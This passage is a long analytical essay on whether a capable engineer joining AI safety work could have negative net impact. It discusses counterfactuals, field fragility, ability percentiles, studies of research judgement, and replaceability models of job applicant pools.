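# Estimating the Net Impact of Entering AI Safety Work

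## What is being estimated

AI safety work aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue ends their makers never intended. People considering the field usually ask how much good they could do there. A very good machine-learning engineer with an offer from a safety team might also worry about doing harm. Her experiments could be wrong, and other people could build on them. A technique that makes a model easier to steer could also make it easier to sell. Or she could do the job well but fill a post that would otherwise have gone to someone better. Could someone well suited to the work still leave the world worse off by doing it?

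Her offer is for technical research. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, divides this into empirical work, which involves experiments on current models, and theoretical work, which is mostly mathematics and reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. Working engineers usually do empirical work. The field also includes evaluators, who test what models can do and how they behave; policy staff, who draft rules and advise governments; writers and campaigners; and field-builders, who run the fellowships, courses and grant programmes that bring in newcomers.

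All of this employs few people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical work and 500 in everything else, up from 400 in total in 2022. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output for about 120 organisations and made an intuitive guess for each, such as 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. These guesses may well be too low. One reader replied that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author's figures for past years rise with each revision and suggested that the true technical count could be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200. The count also leaves out people who spend only part of their week on safety.

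At the growth rates in the same analysis, 21% a year for technical staff and roughly 30% for the others, the total would pass 1,400 by the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and a new count could easily differ. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a rough estimate from the AI companies' staffing that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Either way, the field is small enough that one more good engineer or one more bad decision would be noticeable.

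### Net impact and the counterfactual

The quantity being estimated is the engineer's net impact, N = V₁ − V₀, where V₁ is the value of the world if she takes the job and V₀ is its value if she doesn't. N includes both the good and bad effects of her work.

V₀ is the counterfactual, what would have happened had she not acted. It is the main difficulty in the estimate because nobody observes it. It includes whoever would have taken the job instead, whatever that person now does elsewhere, and the engineer's own next-best option. Suppose she would otherwise have spent five years making frontier models more capable, while an equally skilled colleague would have gone into medical imaging. The two could do identical safety work and have different net impacts.

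80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* has an example that shows how badly appearances can mislead here. A first-year medical student finds an injured pedestrian, announces that he knows first aid and gets to work. A passerby who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and puts the phone away. Anyone watching would say that the student helped. But without him the patient would have had a doctor. (The example gets messier if the ambulance then goes to somebody in worse condition, as 80,000 Hours admits.)

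Net impact has a sign, positive or negative, and a size. A job can be almost certain to have a large impact even when nobody can say with much confidence whether that impact will be positive or negative. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the largest funder of AI safety work, takes roughly this view of his own career. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes him as saying that he thinks the cause is high-impact and is excited to work in it, but has to live with the possibility that his ultimate impact will be negative.

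V also depends on a choice of values. The same list includes the possibility that future AI systems have morally important interests. If they do, some methods of controlling them would do harm that a purely human-centred V leaves out. People who agree on every fact about the engineer's work could therefore still disagree about whether its net impact is positive or negative.

### Before the fact and after it

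N as defined above is an ex post quantity, meaning that it depends on how things turn out. The engineer has to choose ex ante, so the best she can do is estimate the expected value of N from what she can know at the time. Say a project has a 90% chance of doing one unit of good and a 10% chance of doing five units of harm. Its expected value is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so on those numbers it's worth doing. If it then does harm, that is bad luck, which 80,000 Hours leaves out of its discussion of accidental harm on the ground that nothing can be done about it.

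"What she could know" covers more than what she happened to know. If a colleague would have spotted the problem over lunch, the harm was foreseeable, and failing to ask was part of the mistake. The engineer also faces a statistical problem when she compares several options and picks the one that looks best. An option can look best because it is good or because she has made an unusually large error in its favour, and usually it's some of both. 80,000 Hours warns that the option she picks therefore tends to be less good than she estimated, even if her estimates as a group are unbiased.

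Safety researchers use this distinction when they judge each other. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) thanked people who had taken on ambitious safety research that failed, except where the work was likely to be actively harmful. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he would want to limit the thanks to work he was glad "at least ex ante" that people had pursued, and he included the Alignment Research Center's work in that group. His restriction is sensible, because only some failed projects were good bets. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg), which collects the projects on offer at four training programmes in late 2026, also describes them as bets, and a newcomer who joins one is joining a bet that somebody else has made.

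### Four outcomes that get confused

Discussions of "doing harm" in AI safety tend to run several things together. With invented numbers, and with net impact equal to the work's own effect minus the value of what it displaced, they separate like this:

| Outcome | Work's own effect | Value of what it displaced | Net impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +10 | +4 | +6 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful in itself | −5 | 0 | −5 |
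| Useful, but worse than what it displaced | +10 | +15 | −5 |

Most newcomers fear that their work will be useless, which is the mildest way to fail. A net impact of exactly zero is rare, however, because even a project that leads nowhere uses a salary and some of a supervisor's time. If that money and time would otherwise have gone to something good, the project moves from the second row towards the fourth.

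Work that is harmful in itself leaves damage that someone could in principle identify. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of doctors who don't wash their hands and academics who publish false findings because they used bad statistics. In the fourth row, the paper is correct, the tool works and users are grateful, so there is no such damage to identify. The loss consists entirely of something that never happened. Shlegeris made this kind of claim about a whole branch of the field in his reply to Braun. He thinks that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations go on inside a neural network, was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because of the opportunity cost of the people who went into it. The field's interpretability results can't settle whether he is right, since his claim depends on what those researchers would otherwise have done.

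The two losses in the table are the same size but need different remedies. An engineer who fears doing harm directly should look for better supervision and checking. If she fears displacing another candidate, working more carefully won't help, and she needs to find out who else would take the post.

The table omits harmful work that displaces something worse. Work with an effect of −5 that displaces something worth −8 has a net impact of +3, as when a careful person takes a role in a dubious project that would go ahead anyway. Such cases exist, but everyone in a dubious project can justify their role this way, so the claim needs better evidence than claims about the other combinations.

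### Fragile fields

How far a mistake travels depends on where the person makes it. If somebody writes a bad novel, 80,000 Hours observes, the worst they have done is waste some time. In what it calls fragile fields the damage spreads to other people working on the same problem. It expects unintended harm to be concentrated in fields where:

- the field is new and has no settled reputation or direction;
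- feedback is poor, so that people can't tell whether they are succeeding;
- experts don't agree, the problem is hard to measure, and outsiders judge it by the people involved;
- there is a conflict with another group, which could use one person's mistakes to discredit everyone;
- uncovering or spreading sensitive information can cause harm;
- things are already going unexpectedly well, so a random shock is more likely to make them worse than better.

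Global health is a relatively safe area by this account, because it is enormous, nearly everyone accepts it as legitimate, and whether a programme worked can often be measured. Policy and strategy for advanced AI "might be the very riskiest" area that 80,000 Hours recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the job is getting groups with opposed interests to cooperate.

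*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* describes a further difficulty with policy. Rules that concentrate control over AI raise the risk of authoritarian abuse, while rules that disperse it raise the risk of misuse, so pushing in either direction may cause harm. Karnofsky, quoted there, extends the point to technical staff. Policymakers react to what alignment research finds and to how tractable the problem looks, so engineers can influence policy without working on it directly.

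The ranking is a judgement that 80,000 Hours supports with reasoning and anecdotes, many of them about its own early errors, but not with a tally of harms by field. The warning does at least run against its interest as a recruiter, because it recommends careers in the areas it calls riskiest. The more important and neglected a problem is, the more one person can change its course, for better or for worse, so an area can be among the riskiest without work in it being harmful on average.

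### Does AI safety still fit the description?

80,000 Hours drew up its list when the field was smaller and more obscure, and the first condition has weakened since. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. A single mediocre paper is now much less likely to be anyone's introduction to the subject or to set the direction of the whole field. Parts of the field are still very new, though. More than 40 of the roughly 70 technical organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* date from 2022 or later, and early choices can still be hard to reverse in a three-person group or a year-old research topic.

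Expert opinion has moved towards taking AI risk seriously, but experts still disagree about what to do. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which makes it hard to call the worry fringe. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a dispute among many factions rather than two sides, and 80,000 Hours tells prospective technical researchers that people in the field strongly disagree about which approaches will work. Outsiders who can't assess those approaches will still form opinions of the people involved.

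Feedback is about as poor as it was. The engineer will learn within days whether her code runs and within months whether a method catches the faults it should, but not whether it made a catastrophe less likely. Funders with hundreds of millions of dollars to grant are not much better informed. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety grants as "often hard to judge" and says that grantmakers rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling and conversations with peers. Interpretability, one of the largest categories of technical work in the 2025 count, is still disputed after years of effort, which illustrates how weak the feedback is.

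The risk from sensitive information depends on the job. Someone who tests whether a model can help build a weapon routinely handles hazardous findings, while an engineer who maintains training code encounters them less often. A newcomer's natural response to an alarming result is to publicise it, but that can alert the people most likely to exploit it.

The last condition on the list, that things are going unexpectedly well, fits AI safety's funding better than the safety problem itself. Researchers who want frontier development slowed presumably don't think things are going well. Funding has boomed, but it may be precarious. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that the field's major donors are heavily exposed to AI. One person he consulted relayed an AI model's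 estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. A new engineer could lose her job in such a crash, so she has reason to discount the later years of any benefit she expects.

The condition about hostile groups has become more serious. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums, which started in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations for the quarter, and pro-safety committees had become a major funding force. Both sides now have money and a reason to collect the other's blunders. A flawed paper on training methods probably won't interest them, but an exaggerated claim to a legislative committee or a reporter might, and the engineer's colleagues would have to answer for it along with her.

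## What a high percentile of suitability does and does not show

The engineer may feel that the conditions that make a field fragile matter less for someone as good as she is. Perhaps her old managers would put her in the top few per cent of engineers they have worked with. That rank is evidence mostly of how large her impact would be, and much less of whether it would be good.

### Percentile of whom?

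In 2026 a high-school student asked on a forum whether AI safety still had room for people at the 90th percentile of AI knowledge, or only for those at the 98th. Nobody can answer that without knowing which group the percentiles refer to. The top 2% is more than five million people if the group is American adults, but 12 if it is the roughly 600 technical staff in the 2025 count.

If a team hires only from the top 2% of the public, its weakest members will be people who barely made it into that 2%. Percentiles among applicants are the least reliable, because a popular job advert can double the number of applications without adding a strong one, which raises every good candidate's percentile. Daniel and Todd's review of research on performance, *How much does performance differ between people?*, recommends choosing the population to suit the question. One commenter on the review noted that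 Y Combinator, a startup funder that accepts about 1% of applicants, might be very good at picking successful startups or might just get a lot of unserious applications.

It's easy to switch the group a percentile refers to without noticing. tlevin (2022) wrote *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can). In it, tlevin suggested that people skip technical research if they studied reasonably hard for the maths part of the SAT, an American college entrance test, and still scored below the 90th percentile of everyone who sits it. The same post reports a view that even the 99th percentile at alignment is "basically useless", because progress will come from a handful of geniuses. Both thresholds could be right, since the first compares teenagers and the second presumably compares people who can already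 do some alignment research. In May 2023 tlevin withdrew the post's conclusion and recommended governance work to most newcomers, except those with outlier research talent.

### From rank to output

Even when the comparison group is settled, a percentile shows how people rank but not how far apart they are. Figures published in 1989 for tenured staff at Norwegian universities suggest that the gaps in research output are large. About 20% of the staff produced half of the total output, and the more prolific half produced almost 85%. Later Norwegian figures are, if anything, more unequal. Kifinfo's *The higher the position, the more publications for both genders* reports that the top 20% account for 60% of publication points, and Kifinfo's *Women publish more than people think* reports that the top 10% accounted for over 40% in 2019.

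A log-normal distribution fits this pattern fairly well. It describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, which is roughly what happens when many independent factors multiply. Its spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. With σ = 1 and a median output of 1, a researcher at a given percentile produces e^z, where z is that percentile's position on a standard bell curve (1.28 for the 90th, 2.33 for the 99th). The mean is e^0.5, or about 1.65. The top 20% of researchers then produce 56% of the total and the top half produce 84%, close to the Norwegian numbers.

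| Percentile | Output relative to the median | Output relative to the mean | Expected output relative to the mean, if half the variance is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 80th | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 90th | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 98th | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 99th | 10.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

On these numbers, the student's 98th-percentile researcher produces a little over twice as much as the one at the 90th. But the 90th-percentile researcher still produces more than twice the average.

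The last column accounts for luck, because the other two describe output after the fact. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) points out that a lottery also has heavy-tailed results, even though every ticket has the same chance of winning. If half the variance in the logarithm of output is luck, someone at the 99th percentile of predictable ability can expect 4.0 times the mean output, rather than the 6.2 times expected without luck. The same article suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make expected output several times higher. In this model, even without luck, the move multiplies expected output by 1.6 or 2.2, so a gain of several times would require a wider spread than Norwegian publications show.

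The spread may also differ among the engineer's future colleagues. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, studied 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a prestigious fellowship. Their publication counts were log-normal with σ = 0.75, which puts the 99th percentile at 5.7 times the median. The narrower spread could be because these researchers had already been selected, or because the counts cover whole careers, so one bad year matters less. However, 80,000 Hours reports larger differences among the top 1% of scientists than among scientists in general.

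### Why publications are a poor measure

All of this is about publishing, which isn't what a safety team is for. A researcher who spends a year establishing that a popular method doesn't work may get one paper from it, while a colleague gets six from minor variations on the method. Citation counts correct for this a little, but people tend to cite what others already cite, so a slightly better paper can end up with many times its rival's citations. One commenter on Daniel and Todd asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for a researcher who gets 1,000 times the citations, and thought the answer was "not obviously".

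Citations also reward the wrong things for this purpose. *TastyBench*, which tries to measure research judgement by how fast papers gather citations, favours efficiency improvements that many other projects can reuse. That suits its goal of finding work that speeds up AI research, but someone worried about the pace of AI might consider some of the same papers harmful.

The biggest problem is that paper and citation counts can't go below zero. A misleading paper adds to its author's total just as a good one does, and it may pick up extra citations from people correcting it. A log-normal distribution has no negative values either. These data can therefore show that some researchers produce ten times as much as others, but not that a researcher has done net harm.

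### Ability changes the size of an impact

Let *g* and *h* be the good and bad effects that a person of ordinary ability would have in the engineer's job, and let *a* be her ability relative to that person's. Let *d* be the value of whatever she displaces. If ability multiplies good and bad effects alike, her net impact is

N = a(g − h) − d.

If we ignore displacement by setting *d* to zero, an ordinary worker in a job with *g* = 3 and *h* = 1 has a net impact of +2, and someone with 3.6 times the ability has +7.2. In a job with *g* = 1 and *h* = 3, the ordinary worker's −2 becomes −7.2. Greater ability makes the impact larger in both jobs without changing its sign. Displacement allows one exception, because *d* doesn't grow with a worker's ability and a strong candidate is more likely to outdo the person she replaces. But this helps only if *g* is larger than *h*, since a better engineer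 makes a net-harmful project worse.

The weak point in this argument is the word "alike", because ability reduces some kinds of harm and increases others. A good engineer writes fewer bugs and notices when a result looks too clean, so part of *h* shrinks as *a* grows. But ability adds to the harm when the work has a bad purpose, because more people will use a well-made tool than a clumsy one. To make her impact positive in that case, she needs better judgement about what to work on and what to say about it.

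### Skill, judgement and influence

"Ability" so far covers at least three qualities, and a single percentile doesn't show how a person scores on each. Technical skill is the capacity to carry out a piece of work, such as writing the code, running the experiment and getting the statistics right. Judgement, which researchers often call research taste, is the capacity to choose the work and draw the right conclusions from it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between implementation and deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. Influence is how many people act on what someone does or says, and how much they change as a result.

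As a crude model, net impact before displacement is skill × influence × direction, where skill and influence can't be negative, and direction runs from −1 to +1 and depends mostly on judgement. 80,000 Hours notes that multiplying several abilities together produces heavy-tailed output, which is one reason to expect a few people to do a large share of the good. Because direction can be negative, the same multiplication also produces a heavy tail of harm. The two tails needn't be equal, since skilled people may usually have better judgement too, but the engineer can't tell from a high rank in skill alone which tail she is in.

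If a brilliant engineer with poor strategic sense is given a badly chosen problem, she will solve it so well that other teams adopt her method. How much her poor strategic sense matters depends a great deal on her job. If an experienced lead chooses the problems, the lead's judgement largely determines the direction and the engineer supplies the skill. But organisations often reward technical success with a team and a budget, which give her more influence and more say over direction. She can then go from helping to doing harm while her percentile stays the same.

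A persuasive writer with shallow knowledge has a different weakness, since he may have enormous influence but almost no technical skill. Programmers usually see when their code fails, but a confident, flawed essay still reads well, and readers outside the field can't easily check it. Even for experts, good presentation isn't much evidence of good content. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts reviewed AI-written research proposals alongside human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

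The writer can rely on other people's judgement, though. If he explains only work that well-informed people think is sound, and lets them read his drafts, he may be among the more useful people in the field. tlevin quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth as saying that many technical researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their ideas, and suggests that people who are technically fluent without being geniuses could do it for them. The risk increases when the writer starts to offer his own opinions.

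Skill and judgement aren't fully separate. tlevin argued that learning the technical material helps people who go on to policy work tell useful safety research from "fake-useful" research. This is plausible, and it would mean that technical training makes a person's impact more likely to be positive, as well as larger. It's hard to know how much the training helps, because judgement is difficult to measure.

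### Can anyone recognise good judgement?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether experienced safety researchers agree on which research proposals are better. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences agreed 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement clearly beat chance only for judgements that researchers made after discussion and marked as strongly confident, which other researchers shared 68% of the time. For medium-confidence judgements after discussion, the figure was 42%, so discussion alone didn't improve agreement.

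Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would match the confident researcher's choice on these pairs 77% of the time. An alternative calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Because somebody thought the difference was obvious in each of these cases, the 53% is probably a better guide for an ordinary pair.

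One reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. More time would have prevented some disagreements, since in 17% of cases one rater had misread the text. But in another 23% they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. More time wouldn't necessarily resolve those disagreements. Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that TASTE scores people against other experts' preferences, not against how the research turned out.

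Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, did use real outcomes. They showed 25 experts in language processing pairs of competing research ideas and asked which had performed better in published experiments. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs. Choosing the best expert on each topic, with hindsight, raised this only to 60%. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but each expert's own vote counted towards that majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time.

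With 45 deliberately difficult pairs, the true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, most of these people had published on the topic they were judging, so their expertise evidently didn't give them much foresight. An AI system that Wen and colleagues had trained on past results got 64.4% of the same pairs right, so the outcomes weren't purely random.

People seem to do better when they compare pieces of their own work. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked researchers who had submitted several papers to a large machine-learning conference to rank them. Over the next 16 months, the papers researchers ranked first got about twice as many citations as the ones they ranked last, and the rankings predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) found that for 42.2% of authors, the paper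 they ranked lowest scored at least as well with reviewers as the one they ranked highest. The evidence that rankings predict success again relies on citations, but it suggests the engineer may have a decent idea of which of her projects is best. It gives her no reason to trust her estimate of her percentile, because the researchers never compared themselves with anyone else.

Selectors have a mixed record too. Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics, according to Daniel and Todd, and past citations predict future ones in a range of disciplines. Among 2,326 Polish scientists who became full professors, half of the most productive assistant professors were still among the most productive after their first promotion, far more than would be expected by chance. Reviewers do worse with single papers. Su and colleagues cite an experiment at another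 machine-learning conference in 2021, in which a second, independent review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

A Canadian programme rates inventions for a small fee, and many inventors go ahead whatever rating they get, so its ratings can be compared with results in a way that is unusual. In the discussion under Daniel and Todd, a commenter reported that 55% of the top-rated inventions succeeded commercially and none of the lowest-rated did. Another reader concluded from the figures that the assessors could pick out the top 2% but could hardly separate the rest of the top fifth. If safety teams select about as well, the engineer's offer is fair evidence that she can do the work but weak evidence that she would do it better than the runner-up. The team probably chose its research agenda before it met her, so the offer is no evidence of whether the agenda is good.

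## Replaceability and the person displaced

If the engineer turns the offer down, the team will probably hire its runner-up. If that person is about as good as she is, she is highly replaceable, and taking the job changes little however well she does it. If the runner-up is better, the engineer could do five years of useful work and still leave the world worse off than if she had declined.

In 80,000 Hours' example, a medical student keeps a passerby from calling an ambulance. Suppose his help raises the patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and an ambulance would have raised it by 40. If q is the probability that the passerby would have called one, the student's net impact is 10 − 40q percentage points, which is negative when q is above 25%. q is presumably high on the busy street in the example, but on an empty road it would be near zero, and he should help.

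The student also didn't need to displace anyone, since he could have given first aid while the passerby phoned. The engineer doesn't have that option, because only one person can fill the post.

### Posts, money, attention and topics

In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey discussed joining the safety team at Google DeepMind. A commenter could see the move making things worse only if the rival candidate was more competent than Bailey, but did not know how anyone could estimate the probability of that.

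A better candidate who loses the post may still stay in the field by joining another safety team. That displaces someone there, who may displace someone else, until one person fails to find a job. If the posts are similar, that person is the weakest of those who would otherwise have had a job, so the field loses less than a comparison with the runner-up suggests. The chain can end early when posts are specialised, because a candidate who is expert in one kind of experiment may find that no other team is hiring for it.

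Money works differently because a funder can divide it. The *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, a ten-week programme that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, pays a stipend of $5,000 a month and allows $8,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $30,000 per fellow before housing, meals and travel. If a funder ranks applicants and works down the list, one more award displaces the last project it would have funded, which it presumably didn't rate highly.

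80,000 Hours argues that diverting money does more damage when the person asking for it is an unusually good salesperson or exaggerates, when donors can't tell which projects are best, and when the money would have gone to something good anyway. AI safety grantmakers admit to the third of these. People in international development can at least compare a project with GiveDirectly, a charity that could absorb a lot more money. AI safety has no equally convenient yardstick.

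People easily overlook supervisors' attention because nobody tracks it. Even a volunteer can take two hours a week that a supervisor would have used for a stronger project. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors per cohort, so a fellow who needs constant help may well be taking time from another fellow or from the mentor's own research.

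The engineer can displace people from a topic just by announcing that she is working on it. 80,000 Hours believes that by saying it would research careers, it delayed others in the effective altruism community from starting a similar project. The worst case is an announced project that never gets going. Several people told 80,000 Hours that they didn't want to start a local group because one already existed, and that group then became inactive.

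Asking around before announcing a project takes little effort, as does saying publicly that you have dropped it. But people also mistakenly leave gaps open because they assume somebody else has them covered or are waiting for somebody better. A second team on a topic isn't always wasteful, since it may catch the first team's errors. Some announcements attract people to a topic rather than deterring them.

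### A mid-career gamble

Many people, unlike the engineer, have to give up a job before they know whether they will get an offer. MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, models this choice using the example of Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who has saved enough to spend six months looking for safety work.

Alice makes λ applications a year, and each succeeds with probability p, so offers arrive at a rate of λp a year. A job is worth S a year more to her than her present one, counting both its good effects and what she gives up in pay and donations. At a discount rate of ρ, that stream is worth S/ρ today. A year of searching therefore brings an expected gain of λpS/ρ and costs her c. The two are equal when

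p* = cρ/(λS).

The formula leaves out the length of the search because searching for longer increases the expected gain and the expected loss by the same proportion. A longer search makes the net expected gain or loss larger, but can't turn one into the other.

With a cost of $50,000 a year, 24 applications a year and ρ = 1/3, which amounts to caring mostly about the next three years, cρ/λ is about $690, MacKinlay's figure for Alice. She would give up $78,000 a year in pay and donations. If the new job does $100,000 of good a year, and she values a dollar of good as much as a dollar of pay, S is $22,000 and p* is 3.2%. At that break-even probability, twelve applications give her a 32% chance of at least one offer.

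The result is very sensitive to her estimate of the good she would do. If she would do $90,000 of good in the job instead of $100,000, S falls to $12,000 and the break-even chance rises to 5.8%. At $80,000, the break-even chance is 35%. Someone keen to change careers can easily be wrong by that much.

MacKinlay points out two ways the model overstates Alice's prospects. A rejection from one employer is evidence that similar employers will reject her too, so 12 applications are worth fewer than 12 independent tries. The model also assumes she can return to her old job if she fails. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called entering the field the most complicated career move they had made, so six months may be optimistic as well.

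If she fails, she has spent $25,000 that she could have donated. A reader of MacKinlay's post, who was considering AI safety work but gave only to animal charities, described a harder trade. The move would replace donations to animal charities with work on AI safety, and labour-market data would not settle how to compare the two.

### The best size for the applicant pool

Most of Alice's losses are her own. If she takes a lower salary, the world doesn't lose the difference, because somebody else has the money. MacKinlay therefore calculates the cost to the field separately. For the field, the main cost of a failed attempt is the donations Alice stops making while she searches. She would otherwise give $18,000 a year, so six months without donations costs the field $9,000, which at the same discount rate is equivalent to about $2,800 a year.

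In return, the field gets a wider choice. When K people apply for m posts, and K is larger than m, one more applicant means one more person who doesn't get a post, but it also makes it slightly more likely that the m people hired will be very good. The field should want more applicants until an additional applicant's expected contribution, minus that of the person she would displace, falls to $2,800 a year.

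How quickly that contribution falls depends on how much applicants differ.

### The gain over the next-best hire

Suppose applicants' yearly contributions follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. The share of applicants who contribute more than x is then e^(−x/μ), which falls by the same proportion for each equal increase in x. Large contributions are therefore rarer than small ones.

To get a post, Alice has to beat t, the contribution of the weakest person who would otherwise have had one. Among applicants who do beat t, the share who beat it by more than x is

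e^(−(t+x)/μ) / e^(−t/μ) = e^(−x/μ).

The t cancels out, and the margin of victory has the same distribution as the original contributions, so its average is also μ. A bigger pool raises the standard of the successful candidate and the person she displaces by the same amount. If Alice gets in, her expected gain over that person is therefore the average contribution of the whole pool, whatever the pool's size. If she doesn't know where she ranks, her chance of getting in is m/K, so applying has an expected value of μm/K a year.

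With a heavy tail, the margin grows with the size of the pool, K. In a Pareto distribution, the share of people above x falls as x^(−α), and people who beat a threshold t do so by t/(α − 1) on average. A larger pool raises t and therefore the margin. MacKinlay uses a Fréchet distribution, which has the same kind of upper tail, and finds that the gain given success grows as K^(1/α). For α = 2, a pool four times as large doubles the gain.

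The table compares the two, with a log-normal distribution like the one that roughly fits publication counts. Each figure is how much more the successful candidate contributes, on average, than the person she displaces, as a multiple of the average applicant's contribution.

| Applicants per post | Exponential | Log-normal, σ = 1 | Heavy tail, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
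| 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 15.8 |

In the exponential case, Alice's $100,000 now looks much too high. With ten applicants per post, the average successful candidate contributes 3.3 times as much as the average applicant. If a typical hire does $100,000 of good a year, the average applicant's contribution, μ, is only about $30,000, and that is the part Alice can count as her own. She gives up $78,000 to do the job, so succeeding would mean a net loss of $48,000 a year, and trying isn't worthwhile for her however likely she is to succeed.

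The result looks better for the world as a whole, which gains $30,000 a year from her work and loses $18,000 in donations, for a net impact of +$12,000 a year if she gets the job. But she has a one in ten chance of getting it and gives about $9,000 less during the search, so the attempt still has an expected value of roughly −$5,000. This is almost entirely because she stops working and donating while she looks. If she applied in the evenings and kept donating, the attempt would have a positive expected value.

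### Do too many people apply?

People will keep joining the pool as long as the gamble looks good to them, which may be past the point where the field would want them to stop. In a heavy-tailed example in MacKinlay's first draft, the best pool size is around 30,000, but people keep joining until it passes 400,000. A revision lowered these figures to about 11,600 and 178,000. The revised figure of 178,000 is still more than a hundred times the staff of the entire field, so it isn't useful as a forecast, but the claim that private incentives attract far too many people should be taken seriously.

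However, MacKinlay's comparison makes the doubtful assumption that Alice's chance per application is her chance of getting any post at all. The $690 from her private gamble is a hurdle for each application. With α = 2, an applicant's expected contribution falls with the square root of the pool, so lowering the hurdle fourfold, from $2,800 to $690, makes the pool sixteen times larger. That is about the gap between 11,600 and 178,000. But Alice sends 12 applications in six months. If each had an m/K chance of success, applicants like her would collect about 12 offers for every post.

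Counting the cost of her whole search removes the inconsistency. Her $25,000 comes to about $7,700 a year after discounting, well above the field's $2,800. She would then give up earlier than is best for the field, because she bears more of the cost of failing than the field does. In the same heavy-tailed example, the pool would settle at about 1,500 people, far short of 11,600, and her pay cut would shrink it further. MacKinlay's model is still useful for separating private losses from public ones, but it doesn't show that too many people apply.

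The other inputs are uncertain too. MacKinlay invented Alice's salary, her donations and the value of her work for illustration, and says nobody knows how heavy the tail of talent is. We can't estimate it from the available data. MATS surveyed 123 of its alumni in 2025, but respondents chose whether to take part, and MATS warns that they are heavily skewed towards the engaged and successful. A survey of alumni also can't show what the people MATS turned away would have done.

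MacKinlay's model assumes perfect screening, meaning that employers can see exactly how much each applicant would contribute and so always hire the better candidate. This is the assumption that matters most for someone worried about doing harm, because it rules out the case the engineer fears, in which the person hired displaces someone better.

Real employers make mistakes. If interview scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, and both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly picked candidates will be the better one two times in three. Two finalists are usually more closely matched, so the team will choose the wrong one more often. The engineer could therefore have roughly a 40% chance of being worse than the runner-up. On average she would still be better, though perhaps only slightly, because even a weakly informative score favours the person who got the offer.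 To turn the job down on these grounds, she would need a specific reason to think the team had misjudged her.

That reassurance disappears when there is no screening. The first person to claim a research topic hasn't been chosen over other candidates, and a charismatic founder may attract money and staff without facing a competitor. MacKinlay's model covers only applications to existing organisations. A founder can create posts as well as fill one, which makes displacement less worrying, but can also hire people away from better projects.

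### Applicants and posts

Applications to MATS have been growing faster than the number of employed AI safety researchers, although people sometimes cite the field's growth as evidence that it can absorb many more newcomers. Applications have been growing by a factor of about 1.8 a year and the number of researchers by about 1.25. The growth rate for researchers is a little above the rate for technical staff in the 2025 count.

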